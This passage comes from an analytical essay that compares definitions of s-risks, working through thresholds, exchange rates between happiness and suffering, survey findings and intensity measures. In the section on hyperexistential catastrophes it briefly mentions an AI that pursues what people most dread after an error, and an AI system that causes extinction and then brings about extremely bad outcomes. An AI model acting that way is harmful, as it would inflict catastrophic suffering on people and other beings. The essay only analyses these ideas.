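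Baumann's FAQ and the sentence that the Center on Long-Term Risk placed above Daniel's talk both omit the clause, so anyone who takes the definition from either source has a benchmark that includes the suffering of the unreachable aliens.

### Four readings of "significant relative to"

The revised sentence doesn't specify which quantity to compare with expected future suffering. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's announcement proposed three readings, and a remark by Gloor suggests a fourth. Let p be the probability of an event, S the suffering it would cause, and X expected future suffering. X includes the event's contribution, p × S. Suppose for now that the event doesn't affect how much suffering comes from other causes.

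On one reading, an event is significant if its occurrence would greatly raise expected future suffering. Before the event, people expect a total of X, which includes p × S from the event, where p is its probability and S is the suffering it would cause. Once it happens, they expect all of S, so the total rises by S(1 − p), which is S(1 − p)/X as a fraction of X.

The commenter thought that this reading fails for a catastrophe that is almost certain to happen. Their example has a probability of 99.9999999%. If it would cause 10¹⁰ units of suffering, people already expect nearly all of it, so its occurrence raises the expectation by only 10 units, or a billionth of X. The catastrophe wouldn't be an s-risk because it was already expected. People who had a costly way of preventing it would hardly accept that as a reason to exclude it, though one might argue that something so certain is no longer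 a risk in the ordinary sense.

A second reading compares the world in which the event happens with the world in which it doesn't. The difference in suffering is S, which is then divided by X. For the near-certain catastrophe, S/X is close to 1 if little other suffering is expected, so it qualifies easily. This reading also fits the wording best, since the amount the event would "bring about" is what has to be significant. It is the general form S ≥ k × B with X as the benchmark B.

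The commenter also suggested comparing the event with the suffering expected from all other causes, which they thought might be more intuitive. These causes contribute X − pS, so the ratio is S/(X − pS). Unlike the other three figures, this one doesn't depend on the event's own probability, because the benchmark excludes the event.

Finally, one can measure the event's share of total expected suffering, pS/X. Gloor's remark that the definition concerns the "expected scope" of suffering, meaning probability times magnitude, gives some support to this approach.

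The rise in the expectation and the share of the total add up to S/X, because S(1 − p) + pS = S. For a very improbable event, the rise and the difference are almost equal, and the share is a tiny fraction of either.

Two hypothetical events show how much the results can differ. E1 has a probability of 0.5 and would cause 10⁶ units of suffering, while E2 has a probability of 0.001 and would cause 10¹⁰ units. If nothing else causes suffering, X is 5 × 10⁵ + 10⁷, or 1.05 × 10⁷ units. The last two columns give the results if E2's probability rises to 0.1.

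| What one compares | Formula | E1 | E2 | E1, if E2 has p = 0.1 | E2, if E2 has p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the expectation | S(1 − p)/X | 4.8% | 951 times | 0.05% | 9 times |
| Difference the event makes | S/X | 9.5% | 952 times | 0.1% | 10 times |
| Size against all other causes | S/(X − pS) | 10% | 20,000 times | 0.1% | 20,000 times |
| Share of the total | pS/X | 4.8% | 95% | 0.05% | 99.95% |

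At the original probabilities, E1 would count as an s-risk on all four readings if "significant" meant 4%, on only two if it meant 5%, and on none if it meant 15%. The fund manager's 2018 idea would exclude E1 at any of these percentages. If the two events are independent, futures with E2 make up 0.1% of the possibilities but account for 95% of the expected suffering, so E2 alone would be an s-risk.

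Whether a scenario meets a threshold based on its share of the total depends on how broadly the scenario is described, a weakness that the other readings largely avoid. E2 could cover a hundred mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a probability of 0.00001. Each would still cause 952 times the expected suffering if it occurred, but would account for less than 1% of the total. If "significant" means 5%, none of them would count as an s-risk, although together they make up nearly all the expected suffering. This matters because both Althaus and Gloor's essay and Baumann's FAQ argue that s-risks could come about in many unrelated ways, each perhaps improbable. If a hundred independent scenarios each have a probability of 0.1%, the chance that at least one happens is 9.5%. Baumann adds that unforeseen scenarios may make up a significant fraction of s-risks, so an estimate of X also has to allow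 for them.

Real events also affect one another. DiGiovanni discusses persistent states, which are conditions that last for a very long time once they begin and may make later s-risks more or less likely. Suppose that E1 is a dictatorship that makes E2 more probable. E2 has a probability of 0.0018 if the dictatorship arises and 0.0002 if it doesn't, so its overall probability is still 0.001. The dictatorship then adds one million units directly and another 16 million in expectation through E2. Counting both effects raises the difference it makes from 9.5% of X to 162%. Whether the dictatorship itself is an s-risk, or only something that raises the probability of one, depends on whether "bring about" includes indirect effects.

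The same question arises when an event prevents other suffering. In Tomasik's example, human settlement keeps out aliens who would cause more suffering. Such an event can reduce total suffering, and it would then not be an s-risk when compared with what would happen without it, however much suffering it contained.

### When the odds of another event change

When E2's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1, E1's S/X falls from 9.5% to about 0.1%. E1 is as probable as before and would cause the same suffering, but it probably no longer counts as an s-risk. The commenter who set out the readings expected some people to find this unintuitive, because whether something is an s-risk shouldn't depend on how likely we think an independent event is.

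The result seems even stranger when we look at the futures that contain E1. Even with the higher probability, E2 never happens in nine out of ten of them, so E1 is the only catastrophe that ever occurs. It still counts as insignificant, although it causes a million times all the suffering in Earth's past. An expected value can differ greatly from what usually happens, as Althaus and Gloor point out about happiness. They think most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios, so the median future is less likely to be good than the average suggests.

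E2's own ratio also falls, from 952 to 10, because a more probable event adds more to the benchmark it is measured against. It is odd for a danger to become less significant as it becomes more likely, but this does no harm in the example, since ten times the expected total is still significant by any standard. S/X can never fall below S divided by the sum of S and the suffering expected from other causes, so a large event can't stop qualifying as significant merely because it becomes probable.

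People who expect different amounts of future suffering can also disagree about which events are s-risks. Someone who expects 10,000 units of suffering in total would count an event of 5,000 units as significant. Someone who expects ten million units would not, because the same event would be only 0.05% of the total. The more suffering a person expects, the larger an event must be for them to call it an s-risk, although most listeners would assume that a pessimist uses the term more readily.

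For setting priorities, however, a threshold should depend on other events. If a certain amount of work could cut the probability of either event by a tenth, applying it to E1 would prevent 50,000 units of expected suffering. Applying it to E2 would prevent a million units at E2's original probability and 100 million at the higher one. The increase in E2's probability therefore changes work on E1 from 20 times less effective than work on E2 to 2,000 times less effective. Someone deciding how to use a single career or budget has good reason to care about this change, even though E1 is as terrible as before.

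This defence has limits. Work on E1 would still prevent 50,000 units, so somebody who is well placed to do it and has nothing to contribute on E2 should carry on. The calculation also multiplies probability by suffering, as the share of the total does. S/X is a poorer guide. An event that has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening and would cause 10¹⁰ units adds only 10 units to expected suffering, but its S/X is about 950.

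### When there is little else to compare with

A relative threshold can also be far too low. If an event is the only possible source of future suffering, X is p × S, so S/X equals 1/p whatever the event's size. For example, if the only possible future suffering is a 10% chance that one person stubs a toe, the stubbed toe is ten times the expected future suffering and passes the test.

The other readings also count the stubbed toe as a suffering risk. It accounts for 100% of the total suffering, and it raises the expectation by nine times X. The suffering expected from other causes is zero, so a ratio to it is undefined, and any positive amount of suffering exceeds any multiple of zero. One could argue that a stubbed toe is not "cosmically" significant, as the definition requires, but the next sentence of the definition explains significance only in relative terms.

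Gloor repaired the definition in a later discussion of how AI researchers could help reduce s-risks. There the suffering has to be astronomical in scope, for example more than has existed on Earth so far, and it also has to be significant compared with other sources of expected future suffering. If H is all past suffering on Earth, the two conditions are

S ≥ k₁ × H and S ≥ k₂ × X

so the cutoff is whichever of the two amounts is larger. (This uses X for the second condition, although Gloor's phrase "other sources" fits a comparison with X − pS better.) His example of astronomical scope has no "vastly", which suggests a k₁ of about 1. If k₂ is 5%, the historical condition makes a difference only for people who expect fewer than 20 units of future suffering. Anyone who expects 1.05 × 10⁷ units has a cutoff of 525,000 units and can ignore Earth's past. The difficulty of deciding how much weight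 to give prehistoric mites therefore returns only for those who expect a fairly small or very happy future.

The repair excludes the stubbed toe but doesn't always exclude the headaches. Somebody who was sure that the future would be a galaxy-wide utopia, with occasional headaches and nothing worse, would expect exactly as much suffering as the headaches caused. That total would be astronomical and would equal the benchmark, so this person would have to call the headaches an s-risk. The headaches are excluded only if one gives some probability, even a small one, to futures that are much worse. If there were a one-in-a-million chance of a future with 10¹⁵ times as much suffering as the headaches, expected future suffering would be about a billion times what the headaches caused, and they would be insignificant by comparison. Althaus and Gloor would presumably say that everyone should leave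 room for such futures, as they regard extreme confidence in a happy future as a sign of wishful thinking.

Gloor included the second condition for practical reasons. He wanted s-risks to always be a top priority for longtermists (people who think that influencing the far future is especially important) who care mainly about suffering, provided that somebody can do something about the risks. He also wanted s-risks to matter to longtermists in general when they divide their efforts between the aims of different moral views. A risk that was negligible even to people focused on suffering would not merit a share of those efforts.

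### Whether probability belongs in the definition

A reader pointed out a gap in this reasoning. A person could care mainly about suffering and believe that s-risks are preventable, but still think them so unlikely that near-term animal suffering should come first. Someone who dislikes long shots and doesn't simply maximise expected value would be especially likely to think this. The reader thought such a person would probably be wrong, but wanted to confirm that the definition makes no claim about how likely s-risks are.

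Gloor agreed that this was probably the best way to think of it, but added that one could argue the opposite, that the definition implicitly depends on probability, because judging whether a source of suffering is significant requires comparing it with all other sources by probability times magnitude. In his view, this only moves the disagreement to how much suffering to expect. People can reasonably hold very different views on that, and he thought it better to discuss them separately from the definition.

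His two answers fit different readings. If significance means S/X, the reader is right, and an s-risk can be arbitrarily improbable. But then Gloor's second condition doesn't ensure that s-risks are a top priority, as the one-in-a-billion event shows. If significance means a share of the total, the condition comes much closer to doing what he wanted, but the reader's sceptic can no longer say that an unlikely catastrophe is an s-risk with a low priority if it contributes far less than factory farming over the coming decades. Near-term animal suffering is future suffering that people can influence, so it belongs in X, and the catastrophe's share of the total would be too small for it to be an s-risk.

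Gloor called the definition useful as a "pointer", but not rigorous enough to withstand a lot of scrutiny. It works as a pointer for E2, which passes easily on every reading and at either probability. E1 is harder to classify, because a change in the forecast for an unrelated event is enough to move it from one class to the other.

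## Thresholds based on the size or overall value of the future

Some definitions set the threshold relative to the size of the future or the amount of happiness in it. Unlike thresholds based on past or expected suffering, these account for people who are doing well, so even an enormous amount of suffering can fall below the threshold if the future is large or happy enough.

DiGiovanni's guide uses two benchmarks that can give opposite results. The summary uses the scale of the future "as a whole", while the first footnote uses expected action-relevant suffering. Suppose people expect 10³⁵ future lives, 10²⁶ of them miserable, and an event would make another 10²⁵ lives miserable. That is 10% of the expected suffering, but only one life in ten billion. Now suppose an event ruins a tenth of the lives in a future of 10³⁰ people. That is a large part of that future, but if there is also a one-in-a-thousand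 chance of a future with 10³⁵ miserable lives, the event amounts to only about 0.1% of expected suffering.

DiGiovanni probably meant the summary as a loose paraphrase, since the footnote explains the definition. Still, people who object to calling a mostly happy future an s-risk often seem to be judging the future as a whole. They may care about the proportion of beings who suffer, the average amount of suffering, or whether the suffering outweighs the happiness.

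### The proportion who suffer

If U is the number of unhappy beings and N is everyone who will ever live, a test based on proportions requires

U/N ≥ f

where f is the smallest share that counts. The example that Althaus and Gloor give, with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, fails for almost any f. The share is one in 10¹⁰, and the same share of the eight billion people alive today would be less than one person. Yet 10²⁵ is also about 85 trillion times the number of humans ever born, by the Population Reference Bureau's count. Althaus and Gloor call the event an s-risk and are not troubled by the tiny share. In a footnote they allow only a "rather weak sense" in which humanity would miss some of its potential, namely that the future would be better still if those 10²⁵ beings were happy too.

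They have a reason to resist a minimum share, because their essay warns that a powerful AI might settle space and use a small portion of its resources in ways that involve suffering, which would still be an enormous harm. If the minimum share f were 1%, a civilisation of 10³⁵ beings could keep nearly 10³³ of them in misery without this counting as an s-risk.

However, people often judge societies by rates. They don't consider a country more violent than its neighbour merely because it has ten times the population and ten times as many murders. A test based on shares would treat a thousand copies of Earth like a single Earth, and some people would find that more sensible than calling the thousand copies a catastrophe.

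The share of the future that consists of suffering also depends on whether one measures computing power, minds or space. Suppose a civilisation spends 1% of its computing power on simple programs that suffer and the rest on happy citizens, and each program needs a thousandth of the power that a citizen needs. The programs then make up about 91% of all minds. Daniel's example of a universe with a quarter "filled with suffering" and three quarters filled with happiness uses shares of space. He doesn't say how densely each part is populated, so the calculations below assume equal density.

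### Suffering per individual

Baumann's FAQ points out that total suffering could rise even if the fraction of suffering falls. In a comment, a reader replied that the total grows naturally with the population, so suffering divided by population would be a better measure of how severe things are. If S is total suffering, this average is

S/N = (U/N) × (S/U)

or the proportion who suffer times the average amount each of them suffers. It therefore reflects how bad the suffering is, which the bare proportion does not. But it can't distinguish a world where one person in a hundred has 100 units of agony from a world where everybody has one unit of discomfort. The reader saw that a miserable minority could disappear into the average, but didn't find this a compelling reason to go back to totals.

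Another commenter compared the proposal with average utilitarianism, the view that a population is better the higher its average welfare. In a world where everyone is being tortured, this view would count adding people whose torture is slightly milder as an improvement, because it lowers average suffering. Suppose 10 billion people suffer 100 units each, and 90 billion more are added who suffer 90 units each. Average suffering falls from 100 to 91 units, while the total rises from 1 trillion to 9.1 trillion. With a cutoff of 95 units per individual, the original population's suffering would be an s-risk, but the larger population's would not. The commenter suggested that the reader's intuition, that deep suffering matters more than the same amount spread thinly, fits better with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to improving the lives of the worst off.

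Most philosophers regard the added torture victims as a decisive objection, but other people seem less sure. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who thought it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare. In one experiment, about 400 people compared 4,000 individuals at −60 on a welfare scale with 6,000 at −40, and similar pairs in the millions and billions. Total welfare was equal within each pair, but participants preferred the larger population with milder suffering.

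This is weak support for using the average as a cutoff. When asked directly, only 47% of the participants in that experiment recognised that the totals were the same. Participants who were prompted to reflect showed a stronger preference for the better total. When two unhappy populations had the same average but one was ten times larger, people preferred the smaller one, although anyone who cared only about the average would have been indifferent.

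### Whether the suffering outweighs the happiness

A researcher who had worked on reducing s-risks proposed another threshold in reply to a forum question about what to call large-scale suffering that isn't astronomical. The researcher generally uses "s-risk" for suffering that is astronomical and also makes the value of the future negative. By this definition, the questioner's example of factory-farmed aliens becomes an s-risk once the aliens' suffering outweighs the positive value of everyone else's lives. Below that point, it is a "catastrophic suffering risk". The questioner found this odd because the name for the lesser category sounds worse. The researcher agreed that the threshold is naturally the point where extinction would be preferable.

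80,000 Hours describes a perpetual totalitarian dictatorship, under which people suffer indefinitely, as a possible outcome worse than extinction. It adds that s-risk researchers often worry about still worse outcomes, such as a dictatorship that could settle space. The forum researcher needed the word "astronomical" to rule out smaller cases, because comparing suffering with happiness sets no minimum size. By that comparison alone, a last village of 1,000 miserable survivors would also be a net-negative future.

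With H for total happiness and r for the exchange rate, the future's value is

V = H − r × S

which is negative when r is greater than H/S. If happy and unhappy lives are equally long and equally intense, H/S is simply the number of happy beings divided by the number of unhappy ones. Althaus and Gloor's case is therefore net negative only at exchange rates above 10³⁵/10²⁵, or 10¹⁰. Daniel's universe is net negative at rates above 0.75/0.25, or 3. If the suffering were ten times as intense as the happiness, these figures would fall to 10⁹ and 0.3.

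| Future | Proportion unhappy | Suffering per individual (a miserable life = 1) | Net negative if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althaus and Gloor's case | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| One being in a hundred miserable | 1% | 0.01 | 99 |
| Daniel's universe | 25% | 0.25 | 3 |
| 1,000 survivors, all miserable | 100% | 1 | 0 |

### What exchange rates people have

Whether a rate of ten billion is absurd depends on what one is trading. Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, suggests asking people to imagine a new world in which 100 humans suffer extremely and X others live in a utopia, and to give the smallest X for which they would create it. Dividing the answer by 100 gives an exchange rate between these two kinds of life. If the same rate applies to the cases above, someone should regard Daniel's universe as net negative if their answer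 is more than 300, and Althaus and Gloor's case as net negative only if it is more than a trillion.

In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues asked a similar question about a world of 1,000 people, in which some constantly feel as if they are falling in love and the rest as if someone is torturing them. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. Their average answer was 75.6%, an exchange rate of about 3.1, which makes Daniel's universe very slightly net negative. Other participants considered a world in which everybody is happy some of the time and unhappy the rest. Their average was just under 75%, which makes Daniel's universe very slightly net positive. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and both averages suggest that the average American in this study was nearly indifferent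 to whether Daniel's universe should exist.

Individuals differed much more. On the first question, an answer one standard deviation above the average was nearly 93% happy people, or a rate of about 12.5, and an answer one standard deviation below was about 59%, or a rate of 1.4. Across both questions, women wanted 78.4% happiness on average and men 72.4%. The average woman would therefore call Daniel's universe net negative, and the average man net positive.

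The wording also affects the answers. In a follow-up experiment, Caviola and colleagues used a scale from −100 to +100 to make clear that each unit of happiness had an equivalent unit of suffering. When happiness and suffering were both extreme, participants then wanted an average of 72% of people to be happy, or about 2.6 happy people for each unhappy one. For mild happiness and extreme suffering, the average was 82%, or about 4.5 to one. If "mild" means one point and "extreme" means 100, even somebody who weighed happiness and suffering equally should have wanted 100 happy people for each unhappy one, or 99%, so participants were evidently not multiplying points by a fixed exchange rate.

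Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier pilot study by Rozin and Royzman, in which 14 people could press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it, and all but one said that no number of happy people would be enough. Caviola and colleagues note that people can refuse to cause pain without thinking that a world with the pain would be worse. But an exchange rate based on the button responses would make far more futures count as s-risks than one based on the percentages.

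Even one person may not have a single rate for weighing suffering against happiness. Althaus imagines Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only for many years of flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression for one flourishing hour. Her judgment of a future would therefore depend on whether its victims were tortured or depressed. Althaus also doubts that happiness and suffering have objective units, so a rate of 3 means little without specifying which experiences it compares. DiGiovanni avoids units by comparing people. If one person would accept an extra case of kidney stones for a thousand extra experiences of falling in love and another would not, the second is more focused on suffering. This comparison ranks the two people but doesn't establish whether a given future is net negative by either person's standards.

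### "Hyper-existential" catastrophes

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk in Oxford, Bostrom (2014) used the phrase "hyper existential catastrophe" for "some hell scenario", an outcome worse than extinction. He was discussing exceptions to the rule of maximising the probability of an "OK" outcome. If there were a big risk of such a hell, he said, one might accept slightly more existential risk to make that hell less likely.

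To see why the rule fails here, suppose a good future has a value of 100, extinction 0 and a hell −1,000. A policy moves one percentage point of probability from the good future to extinction, and half a point from the hell to extinction. The expected loss is 1 and the expected gain is 5, so the policy is worth adopting. But it violates Bostrom's rule, because it makes an OK outcome less likely and the rule doesn't distinguish between extinction and hell.

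In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page on the website Arbital about the design of advanced AI, Yudkowsky (2017) defined a hyperexistential risk as a "fate worse than death". His baseline for comparison was an AI that quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips. He worried that an AI containing a full description of what people value would also contain a description of what they most dread, and that a small error could make it pursue what they dread.

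The paperclips make the comparison more precise than the phrase "worse than extinction", because they specify what exists after humanity has gone. Suppose that the aliens in Tomasik's example, who would cause more suffering than human settlers, were certain to come if humans died out, and that there were no happiness in either case. The human future would then be net negative but still better than human extinction. 80,000 Hours notes that an AI system could itself cause extinction and then go on to bring about extremely bad outcomes. A future is therefore worse than extinction when

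H − r × S < V₀

where V₀ is the value of whatever would exist without humans. Net negative and worse than extinction mean the same only if V₀ is zero, as it is in a universe of paperclips.

Later usage adds a condition about size. Pablo's online encyclopedia entry *Hellish existential catastrophe* gives "hyperexistential" as another name for a catastrophe that destroys humanity's potential and creates negative value on an astronomical scale. The entry cites Bostrom's talk and the Arbital page, but Yudkowsky's definition requires only that the outcome be worse than a quick death for everyone.

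Bostrom's term is not a synonym for "s-risk", though the footnote in which Althaus and Gloor mention it may give that impression. Their own example shows the difference, since nobody with an exchange rate below ten billion would prefer extinction to that future. Daniel's talk is less consistent. The 2017 text describes s-risks as outcomes that remove everything valuable and add a lot of disvalue, which would be net negative at any exchange rate. The 2019 qualification introduced the universe with three quarters happiness.

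The "hellish" category on Bostrom's grid doesn't settle the question either, because severity on that grid describes how badly each affected individual fares, not how bad the future is as a whole. If a quarter of a universe were in torment, the outcome would be hellish for the beings living there, however well the others were doing.

### Happy people elsewhere

Weighing suffering against happiness is attractive mainly because it allows a comparison with extinction. Althaus and Gloor liken efforts to prevent extinction to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures, and conclude that the tickets are worth buying only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds one's exchange rate. Suppose that extinction would leave nothing of value or disvalue, and that survival has a 90% chance of leading to 1,000 units of happiness and a 10% chance of leading to 2,000 units of suffering.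 The expected amounts are 900 and 200, a ratio of 4.5, so somebody with an exchange rate of 3 should want humanity to survive, but somebody with a rate of 5 should not. Knowing only the amount of suffering isn't enough to make this comparison. But the ratio is calculated across all the futures together, so it doesn't require classifying each one as an s-risk or not.

Weighing also avoids an awkward result of counting only suffering. The commenter who objected to averages imagined so many people in lifelong bliss, interrupted by one pinprick each, that their total suffering exceeds that of seven billion torture victims. Someone who cared only about total suffering would prefer the world with the torture, and would prefer an empty world to either. Nearly everyone else would rank the blissful world first, the empty one second and the tortured one last. Weighing suffering against happiness at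 any ordinary exchange rate gives the same order.

The same feature creates the most serious difficulty, because adding happy beings can remove an s-risk without helping any of the victims. Suppose a future contains 10²⁵ miserable beings and 10²⁵ happy ones, and somebody's exchange rate is 3, meaning that three happy beings offset one miserable one. This future is net negative. If another 3 × 10²⁵ happy beings come into existence in a distant galaxy, the happy outnumber the miserable by four to one, and the s-risk is gone. It is just as strange that the same suffering could become an s-risk again if enough of the happy beings died painlessly. One also has to decide whose happiness to include, because if happy aliens in unreachable galaxies count, they could offset almost anything that happens here.

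Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem the Very Repugnant Conclusion: enough lives barely worth living can compensate for any number of hellish ones. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* notes that MacAskill considers it the strongest objection to his own favoured view, so it troubles even people who are willing to add up happiness and suffering. One can avoid it by accepting the Asymmetry, which DiGiovanni describes as the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. On this view, the extra people in the distant galaxy do not offset any suffering. Most participants in the experiments by Caviola and colleagues would probably reject the Asymmetry, since on average they thought it good to create new happy people.

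A defender of weighing can reply that the victims still matter when their future isn't called an s-risk, and that the forum researcher has another term for their situation. That is fair, but readers can then no longer tell from the term "s-risk" how much suffering to expect, because a net-positive future could contain a trillion times as much suffering as a net-negative one.

People with different exchange rates also disagree about which futures are s-risks. Two people with rates of 2 and 5 could agree on every fact about Daniel's universe, but only the person with a rate of 5 would call it an s-risk. Knutsson holds that positive welfare can never counterbalance illbeing, and that there is no positive welfare, so no finite rate describes his view. On his view, a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches is net negative because of the headaches.

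Gloor leaves the exchange rate out of the definition but acknowledges that it affects priorities. In a comment on MichaelA's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020), he granted that even s-risks under the revised definition might be negligible to longtermists who trade utopia against dystopia at 1:1. If the definition leaves out the exchange rate, the people with rates of 2 and 5 can agree that a quarter of a universe full of suffering is an s-risk and still disagree about how much happiness they would give up to prevent it.

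## How intense the suffering must be

Under definitions based on past or expected suffering, happiness doesn't offset suffering, so even a wonderful future could qualify as an s-risk if enough people in it had minor pains such as sore feet. Adding the word "severe" or "intense" excludes such a future, provided that readers know how bad suffering must be to qualify.

### What writers mean by "severe"

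In a talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel explained severity using the example of factory farming, since people commonly think that chickens in battery cages have lives so bad that it would be better not to bring them into existence. Severity in this sense describes a whole life rather than a moment. The example helps only listeners who already agree about the chickens, since anyone who doubts that chickens suffer much would conclude that s-risks are mild. Daniel also said that s-risks have the largest possible severity, which doesn't fit the example well, because lifelong torture is worse than life in a battery cage. Sotala and Gloor add that future technologies may allow states of mind worse than any that today's brains can experience.

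Sotala and Gloor require "severe" suffering in their definition, but elsewhere call the same kind of outcome "serious" and "hellish". They introduce "hellish" as one step worse than death. In the hospital study they cite, a majority of patients rated incontinence and dependence on a feeding tube as worse than death, though few people would call those torture. If "severe" means worse than death in the sufferer's own judgement, it covers a wide range of lives.

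Both definitions count only severe suffering in the future, but it must exceed "all suffering" in Earth's past, which includes mild discomfort. If mites feel only slight discomfort, hundreds of millions of years of it raise the benchmark, while no amount of similar discomfort in the future counts towards exceeding it. Applying the same minimum intensity to past and future would exclude such mites from the comparison.

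An earlier version of the LessWrong entry on s-risks gave "tiling the universe with mildly unhappy experiences" as an example of an s-risk that very likely wouldn't be worse than death, and concluded that not all s-risks are hyperexistential. Editors later replaced the mild experiences with severe suffering, added "intense" to the opening definition, and changed the conclusion to say that arguably all s-risks are hyperexistential. That is plausible if severe suffering fills the universe, but it doesn't follow if there is severe suffering in only one part and happiness everywhere else.

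Intensity is also separate from consent. DiGiovanni gives two reasons for focusing on involuntary suffering without making it part of the definition. The arguments for prioritising s-risks don't depend on whether voluntary suffering counts, and it is less controversial that all involuntary suffering is bad. Because the definition doesn't exclude voluntary suffering, a marathon runner's pain could count towards the total.

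### Wonderful lives with a few bad minutes

Rozas uses an imagined future to show what can go wrong when a definition refers to total suffering. One can set out the argument in four premises:

1. A future is an s-risk if its total suffering is astronomical and unprecedented.
2. Humanity could spread through the universe until the number of sentient beings is enormous.
3. All these beings could have amazing lives, apart from a very mild unpleasant sensation for some minutes, and that sensation is suffering, however slight.
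4. Any amount of suffering above zero, multiplied by a large enough population, exceeds any fixed cutoff.

The future is then a very serious s-risk, an implication Rozas considers unsound. The easiest premise to give up is the definition, though one could instead deny that such a slight sensation is suffering at all. Baumann's wording already requires severe suffering, so the case is an argument for taking that requirement seriously.

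Suppose that one future contains 10³⁰ people, about as many as Newberry expects, who live wonderful lives of 70 years with five minutes of mild discomfort each. In another, 10¹² people are tortured constantly for 70 years. Assume that mild discomfort has an intensity of 1 and torture an intensity of 1,000. Five minutes is about one seven-millionth of a life, but the discomfort adds up to 9.5 × 10²⁴ years, or 9.5 × 10²⁴ units of suffering. The torture adds up to 7 × 10¹³ years, or 7 × 10¹⁶ units. The wonderful future therefore contains about 136 million times as much suffering as the future full of torture. It also contains almost five billion times as much suffering as there would have been in the past if every human so far had been tortured for their whole life.

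The result depends on the assumed intensities, but reversing it would require torture to be more than 136 billion times as intense as mild discomfort. A commenter on Baumann's FAQ suggested that there may be evolutionary reasons for the worst pains to be extremely severe, so that relieving them is worth very large amounts of minor suffering. The commenter found it hard to separate the facts about pain from the moral judgement. Even with a very high intensity for torture, a large enough population would restore Rozas's result.

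The pinprick case came from the same commenter, who thought the idea originated with Carl Shulman. It has TREE(4) blissful people, a finite number far too large to write out in ordinary notation, but the argument also works with a much smaller number. If a pinprick is one second at intensity 1 and the seven billion victims are tortured for 70 years, about 1.5 × 10²² pinpricks add up to the same total suffering. By an estimate Sotala and Gloor cite, a single star could support hundreds of times that many minds.

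The commenter thought that preferring the torture violates two intuitions: that pinpricks don't add up to something worse than torture, and that lifelong bliss is worth something. Not everybody shares the second intuition. One person who commented on the forum post *Against Negative Utilitarianism* wasn't sure that pleasure can outweigh even a pinprick. They tended to act as though it could, but suspected that this might be weakness of will. They also thought that missing certain pleasures would cause an existing person more suffering than a pinprick does. These views don't support the claim that pinpricks add up to torture.

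### Other ways of adding up suffering

One can keep a threshold on the amount of suffering but measure that amount differently. Let x be the intensity of an episode of suffering and d its length in years. The table applies four alternative measures to the two futures. In its last row, s and h are the suffering and happiness in one life, and r is the exchange rate.

| Measure | Formula | 10³⁰ people, five mild minutes each | 10¹² lifetimes of torture |
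|---|---|---|---|
| Total suffering | Sum of x × d | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Severity floor at 100 | Sum of x × d where x is at least 100 | 0 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Rising weights | Sum of x⁴ × d | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Lexical priority for intensities of at least 100 | Extreme suffering first; the rest only breaks ties | 0, then 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁶, then 0 |
| Lives bad on balance | Number of lives with r × s > h | 0 | 10¹² |

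A severity floor is the most direct way to make "severe" exact, but it leaves out suffering just below the floor, however much of it there is. If all 10³⁰ people suffered at intensity 99 from birth to death, the measured amount would be zero, although simple addition would give about 10¹⁷ times as much suffering as in the torture future.

Weights that rise faster than intensity still count mild suffering, but they only raise the population size at which the problem appears. Squaring the intensities makes torture count a million times as much as mild discomfort, and the wonderful future still comes out 136,000 times worse than the torture future. Raising them to the fourth power makes the torture future about seven times worse, but a happy population ten times larger would reverse that ranking. The wonderful future also stays above the historical cutoff. If one human life-year in a thousand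 so far was as bad as torture, the five-minute discomforts would still exceed past human suffering several thousand times over, even with fourth-power weights. Prioritarianism would discount the discomforts further because the people who have them are doing so well, but any weight above zero adds up in a large enough population.

Rozas suggests counting lives whose bad features outweigh the good. This is close to Daniel's remark about battery chickens, and it handles the two futures easily. However, it overlooks torture in lives that are good on balance. If each of the 10³⁰ people had one week of torture, there would be 270 trillion times as much torture as in the other future, and none of it would count as long as the rest of each life made up for it. The measure also treats a barely bad life like a terrible one, so 10¹³ slightly disappointing lives would be worse than 10¹² lifetimes of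 torture. One could instead add up how far each life falls below zero, but then enough barely bad lives would again outweigh the torture. (Rozas's other suggestion, average well-being, has the trouble with added torture victims.)

### Small steps in intensity

The amount of suffering measured can depend heavily on exactly where the floor is set. Suppose the five minutes of mild discomfort for 10³⁰ people becomes 1% more intense at each step. After 462 steps the intensity is 99.2, which is below a floor of 100, so none of the suffering counts. The next step, which the people affected would hardly notice, raises the intensity to 100.2, and the measured suffering jumps from zero to nearly 14 billion times that of the torture future.

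A softer floor would count only the part of each intensity above 100, so each person's contribution would rise gradually. The last step would then add just 0.18 units per person, but across so many people the total added would still be tens of millions of times the total for the torture future, measured the same way.

This imprecision is tolerable in a definition. "Town" and "village" are useful words even though no single extra inhabitant turns a village into a town. Someone can think Rozas's future is not an s-risk and still want to spare people their five minutes of suffering. The imprecision is harder to defend if an organisation works only on suffering above the threshold and treats everything just below it as unimportant.

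Lexical priority is a stronger claim because it is about which future is worse. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same. DiGiovanni, who cites Knutsson and Magnus Vinding for this view, explains that an act that avoids a net increase in some forms of suffering is always preferable to one that doesn't. If the cutoff is a positive amount of extreme suffering, lexical priority and a floor at the same intensity put the same futures above the cutoff, but they differ in what they imply about suffering below that intensity.

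Vinding used the lexical view to answer a published case similar to the pinprick one, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's "Bliss versus Torture". Vinding points out that many lexical views hold that the torture is worse than any number of pinpricks, so the example affects only versions of negative utilitarianism that let trivial pains add up without limit. Many people who give priority to suffering firmly reject that assumption. Gustafsson has a separate counterexample for the lexical versions.

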